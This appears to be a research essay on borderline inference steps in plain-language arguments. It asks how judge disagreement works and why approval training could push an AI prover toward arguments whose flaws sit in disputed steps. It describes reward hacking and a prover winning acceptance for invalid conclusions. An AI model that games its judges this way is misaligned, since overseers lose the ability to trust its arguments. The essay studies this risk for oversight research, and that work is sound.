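# Borderline Inference Steps and AI Provers Trained to Win Approval

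## Plain-language arguments and how they are checked

An AI system that answers a question can also write out an argument for its answer in ordinary language, with premises, intermediate conclusions and a final claim, which people can check step by step. AI safety researchers like this format because checking an argument is often easier than finding the answer, so a person might be able to supervise a system that knows more than they do. But competent readers of the same argument sometimes disagree about whether a conclusion follows. A system that learns from their approval may come to rely on these disputed steps for the weakest parts of its arguments. No known experiment tests that whole claim on plain-language arguments, although several test parts of it.

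A *step* is one move in an argument, from stated premises to one intermediate conclusion. The *prover* is the AI system that writes the argument. A *judge*, or rater, is the person or model that accepts or rejects a step or a whole argument. Suppose a prover has to support the claim that an inspection firm knew that a bridge cable was unsafe, and it writes this:

1. The engineer signed for the report, so the engineer read it.
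2. The report said that the cable needed attention, so it said that the cable was unsafe.
3. The engineer read this, so the engineer knew it.
4. The engineer knew, so the firm knew.

Nothing here is absurd. A hurried reader would probably let it through, and the firm's lawyer would probably object four times.

### When a conclusion follows

Logicians use a strict definition of entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are all true. One situation with true premises and a false conclusion is a counterexample, and one is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a case that falls short: all the swans that anyone has seen so far were white, Smoothy is a swan, therefore Smoothy is white. The premises make the conclusion more likely,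 but Smoothy may still be black. (Many logicians also require that an argument hold because of its form alone. That excludes "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin", which depends on what "cousin" means.)

The bridge steps all fail even without the extra requirement about form. People sign for reports they never open. A cable can need attention only because its paint is peeling. An engineer can read a sentence without believing it, or the sentence can be false, and in either case the engineer doesn't know it. If the engineer told nobody and resigned the next morning, the firm arguably never knew.

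Most conclusions people draw from reading would also fail this test, so researchers who build language technology use a looser one. Ido Dagan and collaborators proposed the version that became standard, in which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most probably true. The reader may draw on common knowledge. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) note in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that language researchers have hardly ever tested their systems against the strict definition.

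*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses examples to show that the everyday and strict definitions of entailment each include inferences that the other excludes. Any ordinary reader infers from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, but Paris could have belonged to another country. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but the sentence would still be true if everybody lived. Both inferences pass the everyday test and fail the strict one. Conversely, a handful of axioms can strictly entail a theorem whose proof takes a hundred steps, but nobody who reads only the axioms would infer the theorem.

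Korman and colleagues end up with a revised definition, which requires that a typical reader be *justified* in making the inference, and they make it relative to a group of readers. For chemists, but not for most other people, "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green. In the bridge example, if inspectors write "needs attention" only about defects that endanger traffic, then inspectors are justified in inferring "unsafe", but members of the public are not, because they have no way of knowing how inspectors use the phrase.

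Researchers disagreed early on about how tight the everyday definition should be. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues wanted explicit limits on how much world knowledge a reader may use, while Manning argued that the task should feel natural to people without training. Researchers have mostly followed Manning. This makes data easier to collect, but it leaves a judge with no rules to apply when two sensible readers disagree, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found they often do.

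The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification*, from an older annotation exercise, tries to keep both standards by dividing pairs labeled "true" into "Entailed" and "Implied". A pair is "Entailed" if the statement is true in every reasonable world where the text is true. Statements taken from quotations were often labeled "Implied", because what a person says can be false. The bridge argument has the same gap. It goes from what a report said to what an engineer *knew*, but the report could be wrong, and then the engineer could not have known what it said.

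### Entailment trees

An argument with several steps can be laid out as an entailment tree. The premises are the leaves, the final claim is the root, and each step combines two or more statements into a conclusion that later steps can use. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of such trees. Three trained students built trees for 1,840 school science questions from a pool of simple facts, and a different tree author then reviewed each step. The work took about 600 paid hours. The trees contain 5,881 steps, or about 3.2 each. Half have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

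A model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on these trees gave a good short argument that cheese will not melt in the fridge. Things in a cold place stay cold and a refrigerator cools things, so things in a refrigerator stay cold. The cheese is in the refrigerator, so it will stay cold. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures, so the cheese will not melt. On another question, one of their models picked the right facts but made a mistake in an intermediate step. From one person being in a dark room and another looking in, it concluded that the person outside could see the person inside. The format lets a judge point to the exact step that failed.

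The bridge argument is also a tree. Its leaves are the signature and the wording of the report. Steps 1 and 2 are separate branches that both support step 3. Step 4 then reaches the conclusion using an unstated premise, that the engineer worked for the firm.

Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, say that if the statements just below each conclusion in a tree entail it, then the root follows from the leaves. That is correct for strict entailment, but EntailmentBank uses the everyday kind, in which the conclusion of a step is what "a person would typically infer". Korman and colleagues show that when several everyday entailments are chained together, the starting statements may not entail the final conclusion in the everyday sense. Their example is the long proof again, where each step is obvious but the leap from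 axioms to theorem is not. The theorem in that example does follow from the axioms, but a chain like the bridge argument has a worse problem, because each everyday step adds a little doubt. If each of four steps holds with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 0.66. A judge can therefore accept every step in good faith, by the standard judges normally use, and still have poor grounds for the final claim.

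### Who checks a step

Bostrom and colleagues had three annotators judge whether the conclusion of each of 300 single steps followed with minimal extra world knowledge. The annotators did not know which of three systems had written each step. They passed 82% of the steps from the researchers' best system and 65% of those from a model that wrote whole trees in one go. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The steps were about school science, and agreement was respectable but well short of unanimous.

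Language models now do much of this checking. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating how confident an AI agent should be, breaks a claim into smaller claims. In the evaluation, three different language models judge whether the smaller claims together are enough to establish the larger one and whether each is needed.

Another option is to hand the steps to a theorem prover, which is ordinary software that searches for formal proofs and is separate from the prover that writes the argument. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) have a language model write a proof tree in plain language. The system then translates each step into formal logic separately and keeps only the steps that the theorem prover can derive. Across four benchmarks, these steps helped to settle cases where the language model had answered "uncertain", producing 326 correct label changes and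 19 harmful ones. The method works well on logic puzzles, but Canoğlu and Qara note that it certifies only entailment relative to the translation. The theorem prover does not choose the symbols used in that translation. If the translation uses one symbol for both "needed attention" and "unsafe", the second bridge step passes trivially, and if it uses two unrelated symbols, the step fails.

*LogicTrack* (2026), a system for auditing the reasoning of language models, requires each step to list its context, its conclusion, and an "explanation" containing the otherwise unstated background knowledge it relies on, such as that a father is a parent. The conclusion should then follow strictly from what is listed. For the first bridge step, the explanation would be something like "an engineer who signs for a report reads it". Judges who had disagreed about whether the conclusion follows would now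 disagree about whether to accept that premise. *LogicTrack* still needs a judge to assess whether the explanation is properly grounded.

### Completeness and soundness

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) borrows two terms from complexity theory to describe a good checking procedure. In that setting, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when the right answer is "yes". It is *sound* if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the right answer is "no". A good verifier needs both properties, because one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

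Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the terms to language models' solutions to school maths problems. Their version of completeness requires the prover to be both convincing and right every time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this conflates correctness with checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right. They write v(x, z) for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z to a problem x. Completeness then means that v = 1 whenever the prover's own solution has the correct answer. Soundness is a much stronger requirement, that v = 0 for *every possible* solution with a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues say that neither people nor models can be expected to meet such standards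 perfectly in informal domains. They settle for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and is rarely fooled by limited adversarial effort.

These definitions depend on an answer key. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, "correct" means that the final number matches the known one, so a solution that reaches the right number through a bad step counts as correct. A *false acceptance* is a judge's acceptance of a wrong answer or an invalid step, and this test can miss the second kind. In the bridge example, the firm may have known, because somebody had telephoned the director, but the four-step argument would still be invalid. There is also no answer key for individual steps. Under the strict definition, all four steps are invalid and a sound judge rejects the argument. Under the everyday definition, validity depends on what typical readers infer, so the judges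 help set the standard used to grade them.

### Approval training

*Approval training* rewards a model when judges, or a model of those judges, accept its output. The best-known kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between outputs, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses that score well. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the process as inferring a hidden reward function from human preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to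 person.

Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimize it too far. He distinguishes RLHF from training on verifiable rewards, which suits domains like mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a firm knew something. RLHF also works on whole responses, so in its basic form a prover gets one score for the entire bridge argument, which doesn't show which step persuaded the judge or failed to. Some reward models score individual steps, so opinions about each step directly affect the training.

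### How many judges accept the whole argument

The *acceptance rate* of a step is the share of a given population of judges who accept it. The rate may differ between populations, such as bridge inspectors and the general public. A step with a rate of 0.9 need not be 90% likely to be valid. The rates below for the bridge argument are invented.

| Step | Acceptance rate (invented) | Share who accept every step so far |
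|---|---|---|
| Signed for the report, so read it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Needed attention", so "unsafe" | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Read this, so knew it | 0.90 | 0.378 |
| Engineer knew, so firm knew | 0.65 | 0.246 |

The right-hand column assumes that judgments are independent across steps, so a judge's verdict on one step does not help predict the same judge's verdict on another. The joint acceptance rate is then 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.2457. About 25% of judges accept all four steps, although a majority accepts each step on its own. Length has a similar effect even when the steps are much stronger. In a tree of 17 steps, the longest in EntailmentBank, only about 42% of judges would accept every step if the rate for each were 0.95.

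The independence assumption is probably false, since some judges are more generous readers than others. If the judges who accept the shakiest step also accept all the rest, the share who accept the whole argument rises to 60%, the acceptance rate for that step. At the other extreme, the rejections could be spread out so that every judge rejects at least one step and nobody accepts the whole argument. This is possible because the rejection rates add up to 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.35 = 1.15, which is more than 1.

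## What makes a step borderline

A step is *borderline* when competent judges with the same text and the same instructions stay divided as more of them vote. The acceptance rates invented for the bridge argument ran from 0.60 to 0.90, but a rate alone doesn't show why judges split. A step that 60 judges in 100 accept is not borderline if they split only because some clicked without reading or missed a flaw they would concede at once if somebody pointed it out.

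The condition about more judges is there because small panels give unreliable estimates. If exactly half of a population accepts a step, the share in a random panel of five will typically be off by about 0.22, and in a panel of 100 by about 0.05. The cutoff for "divided" is a convention. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, count annotators as having converged when at least 80 out of 100 give the same answer. Applied to steps, this threshold makes a step borderline if its acceptance rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four bridge steps qualify, and the exception is "The engineer read this, so the engineer knew it", at 0.90.

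### Whose verdict, on what instructions, in what words

Whether a step is borderline depends on the population judging it. Bridge inspectors might agree almost unanimously that "needed attention" means "unsafe" while the public is evenly divided.

Whether a step is borderline also depends on what the judges think their task is. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, studied steps of the kind found in entailment trees. Earlier teams had asked annotators, in general terms, whether the reasoning went wrong. Weir and colleagues thought this left each annotator to choose a standard somewhere between strict deduction and fallible common sense. They had annotators rate the premises for relevance and redundancy (and, for science questions, truth), then rate the whole step from 1 to 5 using a list of more than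 30 conditions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 79% of steps, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31.

The comparison makes the new instructions look a little better than they are, because the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had written the list, and they rated different steps from the earlier teams. Still, when they discussed the steps that one had passed and the other had failed, they attributed the vast majority of these disagreements to someone overlooking a condition or a flaw. Tight instructions seem to have replaced much honest disagreement with mistakes that a second look could fix. They also made the standard stricter, since only 27% of steps passed, whereas most steps in the earlier datasets had.

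Small changes of wording can matter just as much. Jiang and de Marneffe looked at conclusions that add a detail the premise never mentions. When a sentence about empty hospital beds ended with the added words "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators accepted it. When "current history" became "current American history", 32 accepted it, and when "all year round" was added to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment, 7 did. They suggest that readers overlook an addition more easily the further it is from the main point of the sentence.

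### Division or noise

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected the best data on how far five judges can mislead. They took 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority answer, and gathered 100 new judgments on each. Annotators judged whether the second sentence was definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral).

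Two of their pairs had started out with the same vote, three for entailment and two for neutral. In one, a person glides along under a huge parachute, and the question is whether the person "is falling to safety". The new raters split 50 to 50. In the other, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. This time 93 raters chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. So one 3–2 vote came from a real division, and the other came from something close to a consensus for the losing side. Across the two source datasets, the majority answer changed for 25% and 32% of the pairs. (The new raters were a different crowd, and a heavily screened one, so the extra numbers may not account for the whole change.)

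Nie and colleagues had to screen their raters because adding more raters does not remove the effect of careless ones. People who click at random between two options will split evenly however many of them there are. Raters had to pass a test on easy pairs, which 40% of applicants failed. The researchers then mixed more easy pairs into the work and blocked raters who did badly on them. The remaining raters got about 92% of the easy pairs right. If judges of argument steps are about as reliable, carelessness might lower the acceptance rate of a perfectly clear step to 0.92, but not to 0.60.

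Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested more directly whether disagreement recurs. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, with no sentence longer than 20 words, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers moved a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false, given the first) to 50 (definitely true). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski discarded 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who gave too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

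If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one bell curve and a mixture that could use several, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. A second cluster therefore counted only if it also appeared in ratings that weren't used for fitting. One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight. A substantial third cluster was rare. Raters split into two groups, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and over whether something really happened if somebody "confessed that" it did.

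More context can increase disagreement among raters. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one, such as a broader term or an opposite. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that picnicking was ruled out and a smaller group stayed neutral.

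Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that longer texts are more tiring to read, and tired raters give more scattered answers. Their other measure, the gain in prediction from allowing more than one cluster of ratings, helps separate fatigue from real disagreement, because random slips widen the distribution of ratings without splitting it. That gain rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs. This is decent evidence that sentences divide people more than isolated words do, though the further rise in disagreement with paragraphs may be largely due to fatigue. Adding context did not reduce disagreement in either case.

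The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for steps in arguments. The raters were crowd workers paid 30 cents for every 20 pairs, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light. Each pair consisted of two short sentences, whereas a step in an argument has several premises and builds on earlier steps. The experiment does establish that disagreement persists after careless raters are removed, and that it is fairly common.

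### Hard steps with one right answer

Asking more judges cannot separate a borderline step from a hard one, because a flaw that half of all judges miss will split a larger group in half too. Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) ran into such cases by accident in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, while studying sentences with an unstated action, such as "I started a new book", where the action could be reading or writing. Three annotators judged each of 76 sentence pairs, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in similar projects.

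For one pair, three annotators had to judge whether a young man who "finished his case" had finished *pleading* his case, and each gave a different answer. Elazar and colleagues argue that "neutral" is correct, since the man might be a lawyer or might be packing a briefcase. They think such questions usually have only one right answer, and that people miss it because they settle on one picture of the scene, as when a reader pictures a courtroom and doesn't consider the briefcase. Elazar and colleagues did no better when they annotated some of the pairs themselves.

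They suggest letting annotators talk to each other, which also gives a way to tell hard steps from borderline ones. A step is hard if the judges agree once somebody has described the briefcase, and borderline if they all understand the point and still disagree. VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, partly did this with a second round of judging that sorted the first round's labels into errors and genuine variation. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) covers 333 VariErr sentence pairs that had received more than one label in the first round. In 117 of them, about a third, at least one label turned out to be an error.

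The same step can be hard under one instruction and borderline under another. All four bridge steps fail the strict definition of entailment, so a judge who accepts one under that definition has missed a counterexample. Under the everyday definition, the counterexample doesn't settle the question, because everybody already knows that people sometimes sign reports without reading them, and judges disagree about how much that should count. Judges of a borderline step therefore know what they disagree about, whereas in an obfuscated argument nobody can find the flawed step. When nearly every judge misses the same flaw, no disagreement reveals the error.

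### Ten sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of Nie and colleagues' pairs and identified ten sources that could have divided the annotators. In the table, the first five sources concern what the sentences mean, the next three concern gaps in the instructions, and the last two concern annotators' habits. The percentages are shares of 389 pairs in the first round. They add up to about 85% because the other pairs had two or more sources.

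| Source | What judges differ over | Share with this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | What a word covers: does a stadium for 40,000 hold "many" people? | 17% |
| Implicature | Whether a hint counts: does "some" mean "not all"? | 2% |
| Presupposition | Whether to accept what a sentence takes for granted: "What changed?" assumes that something did | 2% |
| Probabilistic enrichment | Whether a likely inference is likely enough: someone nodded, so they agreed | 29% |
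| Imperfection | What a typo or a fragment was supposed to mean | 5% |
| Coreference | Whether two phrases pick out the same person, thing or event | 12% |
| Temporal reference | At what time the conclusion has to be true | 1% |
| Interrogative hypothesis | How to judge a conclusion that is a question | 4% |
| Accommodating added content | Whether to overlook a small addition with no support | 12% |
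| High overlap | Whether repeated wording passes for support | 2% |

Only experts could do this sorting, and two annotators with graduate training in linguistics reached a respectable Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69. The sources of disagreement are only potential, since in 18% of the pairs with a lexical source, at least 80 of 100 annotators gave the same answer. An ambiguous step is therefore not borderline if nearly everyone resolves the ambiguity the same way.

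Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that identical vote counts can mean different things. When 63 of 100 annotators infer from Sir James's nod that he agreed, each of them may think that agreement is fairly likely, and the count roughly reflects that shared doubt. When a word is ambiguous or a time is unclear, each annotator may be quite certain but interpret the sentence differently. The count then measures how many people chose each interpretation, and it may not match the probability that any of them would assign.

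### Can anyone predict a borderline step?

If a program could pick out borderline steps from the text alone, an overseer could send those steps to more judges. So far the results are modest. Jiang and de Marneffe trained a language model to label sentence pairs as entailment, neutral, contradiction or "complicated". On pairs with 100 judgments each, its F1 score for the "complicated" label was 68 out of 100. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

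Logical words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" change which inferences a sentence supports, but they do little to predict which inferences people will disagree about. Choi tagged these words in Nie and colleagues' 3,113 pairs and found that they explained between 3% and 5% of the variation in disagreement. A classifier that used them to predict which pairs would draw more disagreement than the median scored 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. World knowledge and loose word meanings probably cause more of the disagreement, though Choi's sample consists entirely of pairs that had already drawn low agreement.

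Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict from a comment's text how much people's ratings of its offensiveness, hate or toxicity would vary. Their predictions correlated with the real variance at about 0.3 to 0.45. They also proposed an index for telling opposed camps from general scatter. It is twice the smaller of the shares of ratings at the low and high ends of the scale, multiplied by one minus the share in the middle. Three raters at the bottom and three at the top give an index of 1, while two at the bottom, two in the middle and two at the top give 0.44. Their models tended to underestimate the index for the most polarized comments, which an overseer would most want to catch. Entailment is a different task, and stronger systems may well do better, since both studies used small models or simple regressions.

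Even a good disagreement detector would not show why annotators disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025), a review of the field, found no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by unclear instructions or by the annotators themselves.

### Lenient judges and different readings

A simple model helps here. Suppose that each step has some amount of support, and that judge *j* accepts step *s* when the support that *j* perceives exceeds *j*'s own threshold:

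accept if q(s) + r(j, s) + e(j, s) > t(j)

Here q(s) is the support that a typical reader sees in step s, r(j, s) is how much judge j's reading of the sentences raises or lowers that support, e(j, s) is momentary noise, and t(j) is the judge's threshold. A *lenient judge* has a low threshold and regularly accepts steps on weaker support than other judges require.

The thresholds have long been used in educational testing, where Rasch models separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions and the strictness of examiners. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same approach to the evaluation of language models and also defines a severe rater as one with higher thresholds. If judges all read a step in the same way, a Rasch model of acceptance is log(P/(1 − P)) = q(s) − t(j), where P is the probability that judge *j* accepts step *s*, q(s) is the step's support and t(j) is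 the judge's threshold. Suppose a lenient judge has a threshold of −1 and a strict one has a threshold of 1. They accept a step with support 4 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, respectively. The probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01 for a step with support −4, and 0.73 and 0.27 for a step with support 0. The two judges differ substantially only on steps with support near 0, so they would look interchangeable on any test made up of clear cases.

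Thresholds and readings also lead to different predictions about whole arguments. If judges differ only in their thresholds, then, apart from noise, anyone who accepts a shaky step also accepts every firmer one, and 60% accept the whole bridge argument. If judges instead read each sentence in their own way, and one reading has no bearing on the next, about 25% accept it. Counting how many people accept all four steps would be an easy way to find out whether judges differ in their thresholds or their readings.

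Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch to the same average and spread, and the second clusters remained. General generosity with the slider therefore cannot account for all the disagreement. But rescaling removes only habits that affect every rating alike, so leniency confined to doubtful cases, as in the threshold model, would survive it. For example, two raters might each judge 20 pairs and both put nine obvious cases at 50 and nine at −50. For the two doubtful pairs, the generous rater chooses 40 and the strict one chooses 0. After rescaling, the raters are still 0.74 standard deviations apart on those two pairs.

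Better evidence for different readings comes from pairs where annotators give opposite answers. One of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples concerns a park that was founded in 1935 and took Corbett's name after India became independent. When 100 annotators judged whether it follows that the park "used to be named after Corbett", 36 said yes, 34 chose neutral and 30 said that the text contradicts it. Strict and lenient judges may disagree over whether a text supports a claim strongly enough, but strictness alone shouldn't lead anyone to think that the text contradicts the claim. Some readers take "used to" to suggest that the park has since changed its name, and readers may also differ about which date the question concerns.

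Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, suggest that annotators differ mainly in leniency. They trained models to predict individual annotators' answers in two large datasets. One version gave each annotator a fixed lean toward certain answers. A second also let the relation between sentences and answers vary by annotator. The fixed lean improved predictions greatly, and models that had it beat the best possible predictor that ignores who is answering. Adding individual interpretations brought no reliable further gain. They conclude that the differences between annotators, though large, are probably "relatively shallow".

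But their sentences were templates such as "Someone thought that something happened", followed by "That thing happened". Sentences with so little detail leave readers little room to picture different scenes. Gantt and colleagues acknowledge that their language model may have missed the features on which interpretations differ. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary with the material, and arguments about real events probably leave more room for different readings than these templates do.

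### Is leniency a stable trait?

A lenient judge matters more if the leniency persists across steps and over months. Gantt and colleagues' models learned each person's fixed lean from some items and successfully applied it to others, which suggests that leans carry over between items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked at four annotators who had labeled the same entailment items and written explanations. One of them chose "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often. From a single label and explanation, a classifier could identify which of the four had written it 57% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. From the average of 50 annotations, it was right 96% of the time. Some of that is writing style, which has nothing to do with strictness, but the result does show that a judge's habits can be much easier to detect across fifty verdicts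 than in one.

Medicine has much better data on persistence over time. In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) analyzed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave in a British clinical examination for physicians. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it without conferring, so any gap between their marks came from the examiners. Differences in strictness accounted for 12% of the systematic variance in marks, and differences between candidates accounted for 87%. Strictness followed a bell curve, with no separate groups of strict and lenient examiners.

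McManus and colleagues then estimated each examiner's strictness separately for an earlier and a later period. Among the 749 examiners who had worked in both, the two estimates correlated at 0.455. The correlation was 0.598 for those who had seen at least 200 candidates and only 0.129 for those who had seen the fewest. An estimate based on 50 candidates had a standard error of 0.19, compared with a standard deviation of 0.33 across all examiners. An examiner's strictness is therefore moderately stable over time, but measuring it takes hundreds of verdicts. An organization that pays many raters for a few dozen verdicts each cannot reliably tell from those verdicts which raters are lenient.

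Findings from workplaces fit this. In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, two indices of leniency for the same 69 people correlated at 0.55, and both were somewhat higher for agreeable and conscientious people. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI system conducting job interviews. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter reviewer's arrival flattened the system's raw scores, even though its scores were improving after adjustment for who was reviewing. None of these studies followed judges of entailment over months, so the claim that people stay lenient about *inferences* rests on analogy with doctors and managers, plus the consistency across items that Gantt and colleagues found.

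### The bridge steps by source

The first bridge step (the engineer signed, so the engineer read) is probabilistic enrichment, like the nod. Everyone understands the sentences the same way, but judges differ over how often people sign unread reports and, mainly, over how rare that must be for the step to be good enough. Evidence about the firm's habits could change how strongly the signature supports the conclusion, and an instruction such as "accept only what is beyond reasonable doubt" could bring the judges' thresholds closer together.

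The second step, from "needed attention" to "unsafe", is borderline because readers may understand "needed attention" differently. Someone who has worked with inspectors may read it as a polite warning, while someone who owns an old car may read it as a reminder to book a service. A judge might also infer that the cable was safe because the report stops short of calling it unsafe, and would then reject the step outright instead of doubting it. A lower threshold would not help such a judge accept the step, but quoting the inspection manual's definition of the phrase probably would.

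The third step infers that an engineer knew something because the engineer had read it. This is borderline because engineers don't always believe the reports they sign, though they usually do, and because many people use "knew" loosely to mean "had been told". On the invented figures, so few judges object to this step that a panel chosen for its everyday good sense would accept it.

In the fourth step, "the engineer knew, so the firm knew", judges have to decide whether "the firm" means any employee, the directors, or whoever had the power to close the bridge. Jiang and de Marneffe class such unstated details of a word's meaning as lexical, but the instructions are also at fault if they don't say whether the question is a legal one. A lawyer and a journalist could be equally careful and strict and still give opposite verdicts if nobody told them who counted as the firm.

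## The argument that approval training concentrates weak moves in borderline steps

Suppose the firm did not know about the cable, but a prover in approval training argues that it did. A *plain error* is an invalid step that nearly every judge rejects, such as "The engineer signed the report, so the directors signed it too". The four-step argument is also bad, but at the invented acceptance rates, about a quarter of judges would accept it if their verdicts on different steps are independent. If the reward follows the judges' verdicts, the prover will learn to write arguments like the four-step one more often than arguments with plain errors.

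The general argument has five premises:

1. Some steps split competent judges, and asking more judges does not end the split.
2. The reward depends on whether judges accept an argument. Their reasons for accepting it make no difference.
3. If an argument starts from true premises and reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its steps is invalid.
4. Judges accept invalid steps that are borderline more often than they accept plain errors.
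5. Training makes the kinds of argument that judges accept more common.

If all five hold, the flaws that survive training concentrate in borderline steps, even if nobody intended this and the prover never tried to deceive anyone.

### The selection arithmetic

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the prover's wrong arguments (those with a false conclusion) contain a plain error, and that judges accept 5% of these. The other 10% rest on a borderline step, and judges accept half of them. A simple form of approval training keeps the arguments that judges accept and trains the prover to write more like them.

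Out of 1,000 wrong arguments, judges accept 45 of the 900 with plain errors and 50 of the 100 with borderline steps. Arguments with borderline steps therefore make up 50 of the 95 accepted, or about 53%. If the prover reproduces that mixture and the judges review another 1,000, they accept about 24 of the 474 with plain errors and 263 of the 526 with borderline steps, raising the borderline share to about 92%. A third round would raise it to about 99%.

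The odds that a wrong argument rests on a borderline step rather than a plain error start at 1 to 9. Each round multiplies them by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 0.50/0.05 = 10, so after *n* rounds they are 10ⁿ/9. If judges were twice as strict about both, accepting plain errors 2.5% of the time and borderline steps 25% of the time, the ratio would still be 10. To slow the shift, the panel has to be stricter about borderline steps in particular. If judges accepted those only 10% of the time and still accepted plain errors 5% of the time, the ratio would be 2, and borderline steps would not make up most of the wrong arguments until the fourth round.

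The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same result. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models trained by reinforcement learning. For any trait that a reader can identify from the output alone, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Here s is 1 for a borderline argument and 0 for a plain error. The average acceptance rate is 0.095, so ω is 0.50/0.095 = 5.26 for borderline arguments and 0.53 for the others. The covariance is 0.1 × 5.26 − 0.1 = 0.43, which is the rise from 10% to 53%.

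Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but training spreads or suppresses it anyway. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, they gave some responses a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good responses and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. A trait that no response had could not spread. The argument about borderline steps therefore requires that the prover already write some of them before approval training, as a model that learned to write from human text surely does.

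This can happen even if the prover never reasons about its judges. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, where a model does something unintended that earns high reward, from reward seeking, where it reasons about what would earn reward and acts on that. Its example of hacking without seeking is the boat-racing program in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which circled to collect points instead of finishing the race and had no concept of reward. A prover could come to rely on "signed, so read" in the same way. People make that inference every day, and it would become more common in the prover's arguments because judges let it pass.

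### Would better judges agree?

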